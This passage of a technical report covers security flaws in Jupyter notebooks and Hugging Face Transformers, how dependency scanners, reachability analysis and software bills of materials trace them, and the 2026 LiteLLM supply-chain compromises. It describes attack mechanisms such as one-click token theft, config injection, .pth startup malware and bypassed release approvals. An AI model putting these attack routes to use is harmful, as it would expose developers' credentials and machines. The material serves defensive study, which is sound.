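Of these 62 commits, 19 repaired failed protection mechanisms, and 14 of those dealt with cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes the user's browser send requests to Jupyter. Another 17 commits dealt with access control, and only four of the 62 were in the category that includes XSS. These proportions are rough because the search would miss any fix whose commit message did not mention security.

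The researchers also collected 60 CVE reports on Jupyter software from 2015 to 2024. Most of those rated high or critical concerned the web interface or access control, in line with the commits. Jiang and colleagues trace this to Jupyter's origins as a tool for one person on one computer. Some commits loosened security for the convenience of single users, for instance by hiding warnings about unencrypted connections. That is reasonable on a laptop but dangerous if someone copies the same settings to a public server.

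### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

The cleaning has failed again since 2024. In August 2025, Nizry reported in *More than just data* that Jupyter did not add its usual protections to links inside mathematical formulas. This mattered little in the ordinary browser version, and according to the advisory, which Debian reproduces, the flaw should not affect default installations. In JupyterLab Desktop, a separate application, one click on such a link in an untrusted notebook could give an attacker the server's token and then control of the machine.

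Jupyter fixed the links in JupyterLab 4.4.8, but the maintainers of the desktop application said it would get no more security fixes. After a two-year gap, Jupyter did release JupyterLab Desktop 4.6.2-1, which fixes this problem and another critical one that Nizry had found. Users of older versions are still exposed.

A more serious gap became public in spring 2026. JupyterLab lets buttons trigger built-in commands, and the cleaning left such buttons working in saved outputs from strangers. OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg* (2026) explains that one click could run code in an available kernel or delete files, and that the button could look like a normal control. The user would see code running and might stop it in time, but could fail to notice a deletion. A related flaw let an attacker steal the login token, also with one click. Jupyter's *Security releases* announced fixes for both flaws in JupyterLab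 4.5.7 and Notebook 7.5.6.

Other flaws bypassed the cleaning. Jupyter Server can convert a notebook to a web page, and until version 2.20.0 it displayed that page without cleaning the outputs or isolating their scripts. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-366* (2026) reports that an attacker could take the token and control of the kernel from a logged-in user who visited the page. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-gx64-gj6p-pc4c* (2026) described a similar danger from a crafted image that a user opened in JupyterLab and then in a new tab. Jupyter fixed this flaw in versions 4.5.10 and 4.6.2.

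Code editors that display notebooks also have flaws. Nizry found a flaw in the Jupyter plugin that comes with PyCharm, a popular Python editor from JetBrains. A person with a notebook open in the editor could be attacked just by visiting a malicious website. To run commands on the machine, Nizry also needed the victim to have installed a second plugin. JetBrains released a fix in January 2026, five months after the report.

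Attackers can also target nbconvert, which many teams use to prepare notebooks for scanning. Hack The Box's *The Notebook You Trust Could Be Reading Your Secrets* describes two flaws that let a crafted notebook read or write files on the machine that converts it, even if nobody runs a cell. The write flaw affected versions 6.5 to 7.17.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-39377* (2026). The security feed CraftedSignal has since listed another write flaw, which affects versions up to 7.17.1 but only certain export formats. Conversion to plain Python may therefore be safe, but a team that scans strangers' notebooks would be safer converting them on an isolated machine.

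The fixes described here require at least JupyterLab 4.5.10 or 4.6.2, Jupyter Server 2.20.0 and a version of nbconvert later than 7.17.1. These minimum versions will soon be out of date. CraftedSignal also lists a leak of login tokens into the logs of Jupyter Server before 2.21.0, and an XSS flaw that a user can trigger by pasting cells from outside into JupyterLab. The records for CVE-2024-43805 and the button flaw describe what an attacker could do and report no actual attacks.

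### What a file scanner and a version scanner can see

Suppose someone emails a notebook that exploits CVE-2024-43805 to the engineer, who runs JupyterLab 4.2.4. A file scanner could find the suspicious HTML before the engineer opens the notebook if it reads the text cells and has a rule for named elements. Few people had a reason to write that rule before August 2024. A broader rule that flagged all HTML and scripts would raise many false alarms, because ordinary notebooks are full of tables and interactive charts.

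The code checkers from the previous section would miss the attack, because they don't scan text cells. NB Defense would miss it too, since the HTML contains no secrets or personal data.

A version scanner could warn the engineer before the email arrived, because it needs only the installed version of JupyterLab and the advisory. It cannot determine whether a particular notebook is malicious. It also has to scan the environment where JupyterLab is installed, because a project's `requirements.txt` rarely lists JupyterLab, which the code doesn't need to run. The NB Defense extension would usually skip JupyterLab too, because notebooks seldom import it. JupyterLab Desktop and PyCharm are applications, so a scanner that lists only Python packages may miss them.

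Checking the version number alone can give the wrong result. Debian added the fix to its own build of JupyterLab 4.0.11, so a scanner that compares only the main version number with the advisory will raise a false alarm. More dangerously, a scanner will report JupyterLab 4.2.5 as safe even if an administrator has turned on `allowNamedProperties`, which brings back the old weakness. Finding that requires a check of the configuration. NVIDIA's jupysec checks configurations with almost 100 rules for risky settings, such as a server that accepts connections from the network. NVIDIA released jupysec in early 2023, before `allowNamedProperties` existed, so the tool would need a newer rule to catch that setting.

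A scanner can also miss a flaw because its data source adds the record late. MITRE published CVE-2024-43805 on August 28, 2024, but the Python community's advisory collection, from which OSV imported its record, did not publish an entry until July 2026. A scanner that used only that collection would have missed the flaw for almost two years.

Updating the viewer is the better first step, because it blocks every notebook that relies on a known flaw, however well the attacker has disguised it. Neither an update nor a version scanner helps against a flaw that nobody has reported yet. Nizry recommends treating an untrusted notebook as cautiously as an untrusted program. The engineer could, for example, open it on an isolated machine with no company passwords, or read its JSON in a plain text editor, which does not render the HTML.

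## Tracing a vulnerable library through connected code: the 2026 flaws in Transformers

An engineer can update JupyterLab in one place, but a company may have many copies of a flawed library in notebook environments, packages its staff wrote and services its customers use. In 2026 researchers disclosed two flaws in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that loads the model in the complaints notebook. To learn what the flaws affected, a company had to find every copy, check its version and work out what depended on it.

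### How the two flaws worked

A model's repository includes `config.json`, a file of settings such as the model's size. Transformers copied every setting in this file into its internal configuration, including private ones meant only for the library's use. One private setting selects the code for attention, a central calculation in language models. According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, an attacker could use it to name another repository on the Hub, and Transformers would download and run that repository's Python code. The victim only had to load the model in the usual way. The attack worked even with `trust_remote_code` set to `False`, which should block code supplied with a model.

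Pluto Security reported the flaw in February 2026, and Hugging Face fixed it ten days later, in version 5.3.0 on March 4. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability among routine changes, without a severity or CVE number. The advisory, CVE-2026-4372, came out on May 24, so scanners that relied on advisories could not flag the flaw until 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

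Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix, but the attack also needed an optional package called `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Automated systems download packages repeatedly, so neither figure is a number of people, but the smaller one is probably the better guide to exposure. Pluto Security argues that `kernels` users were also the most valuable targets, because companies tend to install the package on the powerful machines that run their models.

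The other flaw, CVE-2026-80047, involved a Python file that some model repositories include to change how the model generates text. Transformers should ask for consent before it fetches this file, but the flawed versions saved it to disk first and asked afterwards. The file stayed on disk even if the user refused, according to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk*, a September 1, 2026 note from the US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. The file still could not run without consent.

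CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored this flaw at 7.8 out of 10, the same as the configuration flaw, but Hugging Face scored it at 4.3 in a statement that CERT/CC later added to its note. CERT/CC warns that Transformers might run the leftover file when it later loads a trusted model. Hugging Face replies that the path of each saved file includes the exact revision of its repository, so two models cannot share a path. Hugging Face's score seems more reasonable, because CISA assumed a complete takeover of the machine and CERT/CC agrees that the consent check still controls whether code runs.

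### How a scanner traces a library

Tracing a library through a company's code takes six steps:

1. Collect the imports and install commands in every notebook and script.
2. Translate each import name into the name of a package on PyPI.
3. Establish the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies.
4. Build the dependency graph.
5. Compare every version with the ranges in the advisories.
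6. From each match, follow the arrows backwards to every notebook, service and container that depends on it. (A container is a packaged copy of a program together with the libraries it needs.)

A notebook's imports and install commands rarely show all of its dependencies. The configuration flaw can work even if the notebook never imports `kernels`. The engineer may have installed the package through `pip install transformers[all]`, which includes optional dependencies, or with a command typed in a terminal, which leaves no trace in the notebook. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of published notebooks did not document their external dependencies.

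Import names are also unreliable as package names. Code that uses OpenCV, a library for working with images, imports `cv2`, but the package on PyPI is `opencv-python`, as *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) points out. The package for `sklearn` is `scikit-learn`. If the packages are installed, the scanner can look up which one a module belongs to, because each package keeps a list of the modules it installed. Otherwise it needs a table of known names. Some modules could come from any of several packages. For example, `cv2` is also in a variant of OpenCV for servers, which has a different package name and version history.

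*Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) describes a safe way to translate imports into PyPI package names for old Kaggle notebooks. It uses pigar, a tool that reads the code's syntax tree and lists the packages without running anything. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) uses a riskier method. Its program runs the notebook and, when an error reports a missing module, installs a package of that name. If the installation fails, the program queries a language model for the correct name and tries again. This is a sensible way to revive an old notebook on an isolated machine, but it could do harm as a security check because a wrong guess might install a malicious package.

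### Why an unpinned notebook has no single right answer

The complaints notebook installs Transformers without naming a version. On a clean machine with a recent version of Python, it would have installed 5.2.0 on March 3, 2026 and 5.3.0 two days later. Going by the dates in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), it would have installed 5.9.0 just after Hugging Face released that version on May 20, and 5.22.0 at the end of October. The March 3 installation has both flaws and the October one has neither, even though the notebook file is identical.

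Even the date does not determine the version. If the machine already has a copy of Transformers, pip keeps it, because the line accepts any version. Transformers 5.9.0 needs Python 3.10 or later, so pip would install an older release on an older Python.

A lock file, which pins the version of every package in a project, removes this uncertainty, but creating one afterwards is often difficult. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tried to generate lock files for 220 Python projects that had none and succeeded for 42, compared with 532 of 552 Rust projects. They used only Poetry for the Python projects, and other tools might have succeeded for more. A new lock file also records the versions that the tool selects today, which may not be the ones the author used.

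Sometimes no set of versions satisfies a package's dependencies. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports that dependency resolution failed for 237,693 PyPI packages, or 38.6% of those tried. Some relied on packages that no longer existed, and others needed a newer version of Python than the 3.10 the researchers used.

Researchers have tried several ways to infer the missing versions. The Kaggle study used versions that were current when the author submitted the notebook. SnifferDog, a tool covered in *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook*, compares the functions a notebook calls with a database of the functions in each library version. Researchers can also use a language model to guess the versions, but the guesses need checking. In an example from *DI-BENCH* (2025), a model specified scikit-learn 1.1.0 where the project needed 1.2.2 or later, and the code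 failed.

These methods aim to get a notebook running, so any compatible version will do. *Towards Automatically Inferring Constraints to Identify Implicit Assumptions in Data Analysis* (2026) goes further and proposes running the code under each compatible set of versions, then comparing the results to find the most likely set. That could identify a release that changed a calculation, but probably not one that only fixed a security flaw. For example, a notebook that loads a harmless model should give the same results with Transformers 5.2.0 and 5.3.0.

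If a notebook does not pin the library's version and a scanner cannot inspect the original machine, the scanner should report the possible versions and which of them are vulnerable.

### Matching versions to advisories

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as affected by the configuration flaw. CERT/CC originally listed versions 4.49.0–5.8.1 as affected by the file-writing flaw, and no fix was available. On September 24, after hearing from Hugging Face, it changed the range to 4.57.0–5.16.1 and named 5.17.0 as the fixed version.

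| Transformers version | Configuration flaw | File-writing flaw, original range | File-writing flaw, revised range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.0 | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| 5.3.0 | Not affected | Affected | Affected |
| 5.9.0 | Not affected | Not affected | Affected |
| 5.17.0 | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected |

A company that upgraded from 5.2.0 to 5.3.0 removed the configuration flaw but kept the file-writing flaw. A company running 5.9.0 would have passed a scan in early September and failed the same scan a month later, although nothing on its machines had changed. Scanners therefore have to compare the installed software with the advisories again whenever either changes.

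A program that compares versions as text, character by character, puts 5.16.1 before 5.3.0 because 1 comes before 3, so it would wrongly report the configuration flaw in 5.16.1. The test release 5.0.0rc1 came out before 5.0.0 and counts as a lower version, but Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) note in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* that some tools ignore test releases unless the advisory names them.

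Advisories for the same flaw can also differ. Pluto Security found that the dangerous code first appeared in version 4.56.0, so a scanner that follows the PyPI record will raise a false alarm for version 4.50.0. A second record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), describes the flaw by its place in the source code's history. Its range also ends at 5.3.0, but its list of individual affected versions includes none from the 5 series, so a scanner that checked only the list would miss 5.2.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) has the revised range for the file-writing flaw but lists the source-code repository instead of the PyPI package, so a scanner that searches by PyPI name would need another source for that flaw.

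A version that passes both checks can still have other flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* describes one in Transformers 5.2.0 that affects LightGlue, an image-matching model. When loading a LightGlue model, the library took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration, so an attacker could turn the setting on even if the user had turned it off.

### Walking the graph backwards

Suppose the complaints company also has a package of its own, `triage-tools`, which uses Transformers. A second notebook and a customer service both use that package. The arrows point from each item to what it needs:

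```text
complaints.ipynb        -> transformers 5.3.0
triage-tools 1.4        -> transformers 5.3.0
weekly_report.ipynb     -> triage-tools 1.4
urgency-api container   -> triage-tools 1.4
```

The scanner starts at Transformers 5.3.0 and finds everything with an arrow to it, which is the complaints notebook and `triage-tools`. It then repeats the search for each of those and finds the weekly report and the container. Nothing in the graph depends on these two, so the search stops. The scanner keeps a list of the items it has visited so that it doesn't loop forever when two packages require each other. A text search for "transformers" in the company's notebooks would have found only `complaints.ipynb`.

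Upgrading Transformers on one laptop won't fix everything, because the container has its own copy. Someone has to rebuild the container after checking that `triage-tools` works with the new version. If the copies are different versions, the graph needs a separate entry for each.

Inventories tend to miss packages in containers. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 images (the files from which containers start) on the public site Docker Hub. In 51% of them, someone had installed at least one package by hand, and well-known inventory tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations. A package missing from the inventory has no arrows, so the backward search will never reach the services that use it.

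Python packages can also contain hidden libraries written in other languages, such as C. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) examined the 100,000 most popular Python packages for copies of libraries with selected known flaws. It found 39 packages, with more than 47 million combined monthly downloads, whose Python code could reach the flawed function. A scanner that only checks Python packages' version numbers against advisories for those packages could miss all 39.

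### A risky setting inside a dependency

A library can be dangerous because of how it uses another library. InstructLab is an open-source tool for customising language models. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2522* (2026), its training script always sets `trust_remote_code` to `True` when it loads a model from the Hub. A user who trains with a malicious model therefore runs that model's code without typing or seeing the setting.

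A scan of the user's own code for `trust_remote_code=True` finds nothing, because the line is in InstructLab's code. Updating Transformers does not help either, because Transformers works as intended when InstructLab passes it this setting. A scanner can catch the problem by checking the installed version of InstructLab against the advisory. It could also apply its code rules to the installed packages, which would work before anyone had written an advisory but would raise more alarms, many of them about legitimate uses.

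OSV lists every version up to 0.26.1 as affected and names no fixed version. A scanner that applies this range literally will pass any later release, whether or not the developers have changed the script. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6859* (2026) covers the same flaw in the system images of Red Hat's AI product. It lists four images built for Nvidia's CUDA as affected and two built for AMD's ROCm as unaffected. The product's name and version are therefore not enough to tell whether a machine has the flaw. Red Hat tells users that, until they have a fix, they should load only models from trusted sources and consider running InstructLab in an isolated environment.

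### Whether the code can reach the flaw

A version match shows that flawed code is present, but not that anything uses it. For reachability analysis, the scanner builds a call graph, in which each point is a function and each arrow is a call from one function to another. It then follows the arrows from the places where the program can start to see whether they lead to the flawed function.

The file-writing flaw makes a good example because the path changed between versions. According to Hugging Face's statement in the CERT/CC note, loading a model in the ordinary way was enough to trigger it in the last releases of the 4 series, if the repository contained the file. From 5.0.0, the user's code also had to pass an argument called `custom_generate`:

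```text
Transformers 4.57.0 to 4.57.6
  cell 3 -> from_pretrained -> load_custom_generate -> file saved

Transformers 5.0.0 to 5.16.1
  cell 3 -> from_pretrained
  call with custom_generate -> load_custom_generate -> file saved
```

The complaints notebook loads its model without that argument. Versions 4.57.6 and 5.3.0 both match the advisory, but of the two, the notebook can reach the flaw only with 4.57.6.

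Python makes such conclusions fragile because a program can decide what to call while it runs. Suppose the engineer adds a cell that reads its options from a file:

```python
options = json.load(open("settings.json"))
model.generate(**inputs, **options)
```

The second line passes on whatever options the file contains. If `custom_generate` is one of them, the notebook reaches the flaw, but a scanner that reads only the code can't detect this. Python programs also store functions in variables and lists and call them later, so the function's name doesn't appear where it is called.

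Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested how often a verdict of "not reachable" is wrong. They used Joern, an open-source code analysis tool, to build call graphs of two small Python programs. They then ran the programs and recorded which functions were called. Any function called during a run is reachable, so a "not reachable" verdict for any of these functions was an error.

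For asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph showed 123 of 134 functions as unreachable, but 113 of those ran. For Sublist3r, which searches for a website's subdomains, it showed 24 functions as unreachable, but 19 of those ran. Asciinema saves the user's chosen command in a variable and calls it later, so the graph had no arrow to the command or to anything below it. Adding four missing arrows to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

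The code checker Semgrep reported six security findings in the two programs. The graph marked five of them as unreachable, but all five were in functions that ran. The researchers also tried a rule that changes doubtful verdicts to "unknown". It did so for 62 of the 113 wrongly excluded functions in asciinema, but for none of the five security findings.

These results are poor, but they do not give an error rate for Python in general, because the researchers chose two programs for which Joern's graph differed from a hand-drawn one and wrote some of the test runs after seeing the verdicts. However, asciinema's own test script, which they did not change, ran 86 of the 123 excluded functions. The hand-drawn graph was not much safer. Both graphs showed the same 66 asciinema functions as unreachable, but 57 of them ran.

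*CPyGraph* (2026) reports much better results for a new Python tool, whose call graphs had 98.9% precision and 100% recall. That test used a fixed set of prepared questions with known answers, so it could include only difficulties that somebody had anticipated. CPyGraph may also be better than Joern, and running both on the same real programs would show by how much. An earlier study cited by Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski compared the call graphs of another tool, PyCG, with the calls that 39 real Python projects made when they ran. The graphs contained only 49% of those calls. Most of the missing calls were to Python's built-in types, so the figure probably overstates the risk of missing a flaw in a library.

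### How far scanners disagree

Two scanners can disagree because they find different packages or match the same packages to different advisories. *Software Dark Matter* cites a test in which nine tools scanned the same Java and JavaScript application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies.

Inventory tools disagree far less about packages when they read lock files. When Zhou and colleagues gave two popular tools, Syft and Trivy, the same 65 Python lock files, both listed the same 1,997 dependencies. The researchers took the correct answers from the same lock files, so the test shows that the tools copy the list accurately, but not whether that list matches what is installed on the machine.

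Inventories are less dependable without lock files, and a longer one is not necessarily better. In *Beyond Compliance* (2026), GitHub's tool listed more Python components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's had higher precision and recall. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* found that GitHub's tool got the version right for about two thirds of Python packages. The tools can also make mistakes when a project departs slightly from convention, for example by listing its libraries in `install.txt` instead of `requirements.txt`.

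Mandl and colleagues measured the disagreement about advisories. In March 2026 they gave five scanners and advisory services identical lists of packages and versions, so that nothing depended on finding them. For Python, the right answers were 250 entries from OSV, covering 76 packages:

| Tool or service | Share of OSV's entries it found | Share of its reports that OSV also listed |
|---|---|---|
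| Snyk | 95% | 67% |
| Trivy | 94% | 72% |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 86% | 40% |
| OSS Index | 78% | 53% |
| Dependency-Track | 69% | 66% |

Dependency-Track missed 78 of the 250 Python entries but found all the Java and JavaScript entries, so a good overall score may hide a weakness in Python. The last column may understate precision, because a report missing from OSV may still describe a real flaw. OSV itself would score 100% in both columns because its entries were used as the correct answers. Using two scanners with different advisory sources should catch more flaws, but it would also produce more duplicates and false alarms to sort through.

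### Should reachability decide what to fix?

Reachability analysis is useful because most version matches are false alarms. Zhou and colleagues examined 113 reported vulnerabilities in 16 projects by hand and confirmed nine. In the four Python projects, they confirmed four of 28, and all four were in the music organiser beets. An analysis of function calls removed 61.9% of the false alarms. Developers who see mostly irrelevant warnings may start to ignore even the serious ones.

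The 92% false-alarm rate depends on the researchers' definition of a false alarm, which mostly covered projects that had the flawed version but did not use the flawed code. That is reasonable if the project never changes, but adding one argument to a notebook cell can make the notebook use the flawed code, and usually nobody reviews the change.

Advisories often don't name the flawed function in machine-readable form, so a person has to work out what the scanner should look for. Reachability is also the wrong test for a malicious release, which can do damage during installation.

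Because the analysis can miss many calls, it is better for deciding what to fix first than what to leave unfixed. If it finds a path to a flaw, that is a good reason to act today; otherwise the flaw can wait for the next routine upgrade, but it still needs fixing. If the complaints notebook has Transformers 5.2.0 and `kernels`, the configuration flaw is urgent because simply loading a model reaches it. The file-writing flaw could wait, but a single upgrade to 5.17.0 fixes both, so the ranking hardly matters here.

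Suppliers can pass such verdicts on to customers in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange). They can use a VEX statement to declare a product "not affected" because the flawed code is unreachable. Zhou and colleagues point out that the format only communicates this claim. Someone still has to do the analysis, and any mistakes in it can mislead customers who rely on the statement.

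### Bills of materials for software, data and models

A company that keeps an up-to-date bill of materials can look up its dependencies each time an advisory comes out instead of tracing them again. The two most common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both began with software but can now also describe datasets and models. CycloneDX added this in version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX added separate profiles for AI and for datasets in version 3.0 (2024).

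Cut down to four components, a CycloneDX file for the complaints service might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    { "type": "application", "bom-ref": "urgency-api", "name": "urgency-api" },
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "transformers",
      "name": "transformers", "version": "5.17.0",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/transformers@5.17.0" },
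    { "type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "urgency-model",
      "name": "urgency-model", "version": "3",
      "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [ { "ref": "complaints-data" } ] } } },
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "complaints-data",
      "name": "example-org/complaints" }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "urgency-api", "dependsOn": ["transformers", "urgency-model"] }
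  ]
}
```

The `purl` gives the package's name, version and source in a standard form, which avoids confusion between import names and package names. The model's entry points to the dataset used to train it. If someone later finds poisoned complaints in that dataset, the company can trace the problem from the dataset to the model and then to the service, just as it did from Transformers. The dataset's entry should also include its exact revision and a hash, so the company can tell whether it trained on the poisoned copy.

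The file's quality depends on the process that produces it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that different tools often generate different bills of materials from the same source code. Scanners can fill in the libraries from a lock file, but a lock file does not list datasets or models, so the training code or the engineer has to record those.

The United States published a list of minimum contents for software bills of materials in 2021. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring manufacturers who sell software or connected devices in the EU to keep a machine-readable bill of materials from December 2027. Since September 11, 2026, these manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This is hard to do without knowing which products contain the vulnerable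 library.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary need not identify exact dataset versions. The Cyber Resilience Act's minimum for a bill of materials covers only top-level dependencies, so one for the urgency service could comply by listing `triage-tools` and leaving out Transformers.

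## Malicious releases of a trusted library: the two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source Python library that lets a program call more than 100 language models in one common format. Upgrading to those versions put users at risk, whereas upgrading Transformers fixed its accidental flaws. Many companies also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that passes requests to the models, tracks spending and stores the company's API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers.

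Those keys make LiteLLM a valuable target. Park (2026) points out in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* that a break-in at one LiteLLM server exposes every model account behind it. The library is also widely used. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports it in 36% of cloud environments, and PyPI records 15 to 20 million installations a week.

### How a security scanner gave away the publishing key

LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy, the scanner that NB Defense also uses to find vulnerable libraries. On March 19, 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP used one of the Trivy project's service accounts to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also changed 75 of the 76 tags of trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. A tag is a label that its owner can move from one version of the code to another, so a project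 that used an older tag could receive the malicious code.

LiteLLM's build fetched the Trivy scanner without pinning a version. The malicious copy searched the build machine's memory and sent the attackers the token LiteLLM used to publish to PyPI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites the security firm Forcepoint. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists two causes besides the unpinned scanner. All build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could reach credentials that only the publishing step needed. The credentials were also long-lived, so they still worked after the scan finished.

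On March 24 the attackers used the token to upload two versions to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Their code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, notes that a company that audited only the repository would have found nothing. Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP.

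### How long the March releases were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which stops people from installing a package. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, well after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. If PyPI counted from the first upload, the quarantine began at about 13:11 UTC.

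In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times, or nearly 800 times a minute. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of them do not pin the version, which means they would accept a new release within minutes of its appearance. The estimate is rough because it assumes that installations are spread evenly through the week.

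### Why the malware ran without an import

The two March versions started their malicious code in different ways. In 1.82.7, the code was in one of the gateway's files, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 had the same file and a `.pth` startup file.

When Python starts, it reads any `.pth` files in the folder that holds installed libraries. These files usually list other folders to search for code, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with `import`. Developers use this legitimately, for example to prepare a testing tool before the program under test begins. An attacker can use it to run code every time Python starts, whatever program it is running.

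If the engineer's machine has LiteLLM 1.82.8 installed when they open the complaints notebook, the malware runs as soon as the kernel starts, before the first cell, because the kernel is a Python process. It runs again with every `pip` command, because pip is also a Python program. A scanner that lists the notebook's imports would miss LiteLLM because the notebook never imports it, and reachability analysis would fail for the same reason.

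The October release also used a `.pth` file, together with `sitecustomize.py`, a module that Python loads at startup if it finds one.

Import lines are more informative when malware runs only on import. On May 11, 2026, the security firm Aikido discovered an attack that had put malicious code into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the official library for calling Mistral's models. That code ran when a program imported `mistralai`. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's servers and neither installs nor imports the package. A scan of imports could have separated exposed programs from safe ones here, if it also covered the libraries each program uses.

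### How LiteLLM arrives without anyone asking for it

FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, was the first company to report the March attack. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company installed the new version unintentionally, as a dependency of a plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor. The startup file launched a second Python process to steal data. That process also read the startup file and launched a third, and the processes multiplied until an engineer's machine crashed. FutureSearch considers this a bug in the malware, and the engineer might not have noticed the attack without the crash.

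LiteLLM can also come with frameworks for building AI agents and other tools that call several models. Suppose the complaints company uses an invented package, `reply-drafter`, that writes answers to customers:

```text
complaints.ipynb -> reply-drafter 2.1 -> litellm (1.80 or later)
```

If the engineer had installed `reply-drafter` on a clean machine at 11:00 UTC on March 24, pip would have chosen LiteLLM 1.82.8. Pinning `reply-drafter` to version 2.1 would have made no difference, because the package accepts any recent version of LiteLLM. The engineer would have needed a lock file that also pinned the transitive dependencies.

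LiteLLM's official container images were not affected because their build pinned its dependencies and did not use the malicious packages from PyPI. A company that built its own image that morning with an unpinned `pip install litellm` could have installed one of those packages.

### How the official pipeline came to publish malware in October

The second attack began on May 27, 2026, when someone at LiteLLM saved a configuration file to a public repository with the master key to an internal system still in it. NVIDIA and Wiz found the same kind of mistake in notebooks. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company quickly noticed, removed the file from the repository's visible history and recognized that the exposed keys needed to be cancelled, but failed to cancel the master key.

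The key gave access to an experimental platform where AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The platform submitted these proposals using an unrestricted GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform and stole the token, which gave control of every repository. GitHub issues such tokens after two-factor login, so the attacker did not have to pass that check.

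The attacker next ran code in LiteLLM's build system to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM kept its release process in a separate repository with strict approval rules. The attacker proposed a change that would make the process fetch its code from a different repository, but nobody approved it. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and made the change. The substitute repository was `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026).

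A release normally needed approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. Keeping the rule would therefore have made the attack easier to notice, but might not have stopped it.

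The pipeline published LiteLLM 1.107.0 on October 21, first on PyPI and a few minutes later as container images on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry. Four image tags pointed to the malicious version, including `latest`, which many people use to get the newest release.

| Release | Where | Available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | PyPI | March 24, 10:39 to about 13:11 | 2 h 32 min |
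| 1.107.0 | PyPI | October 21, 11:40 to 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
| 1.107.0 | GitHub's container registry | October 21, 11:47 to 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| 1.107.0 | Docker Hub | October 21, 11:47 to 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

The security company Upwind was the first to report the October release. LiteLLM learned of the problem shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after publication. In March, PyPI had received its first report after almost exactly as long, but blocking the package took another 72 minutes, compared with roughly 25 in October. The Docker Hub images stayed up longer because it was early morning on the US west coast and LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access.

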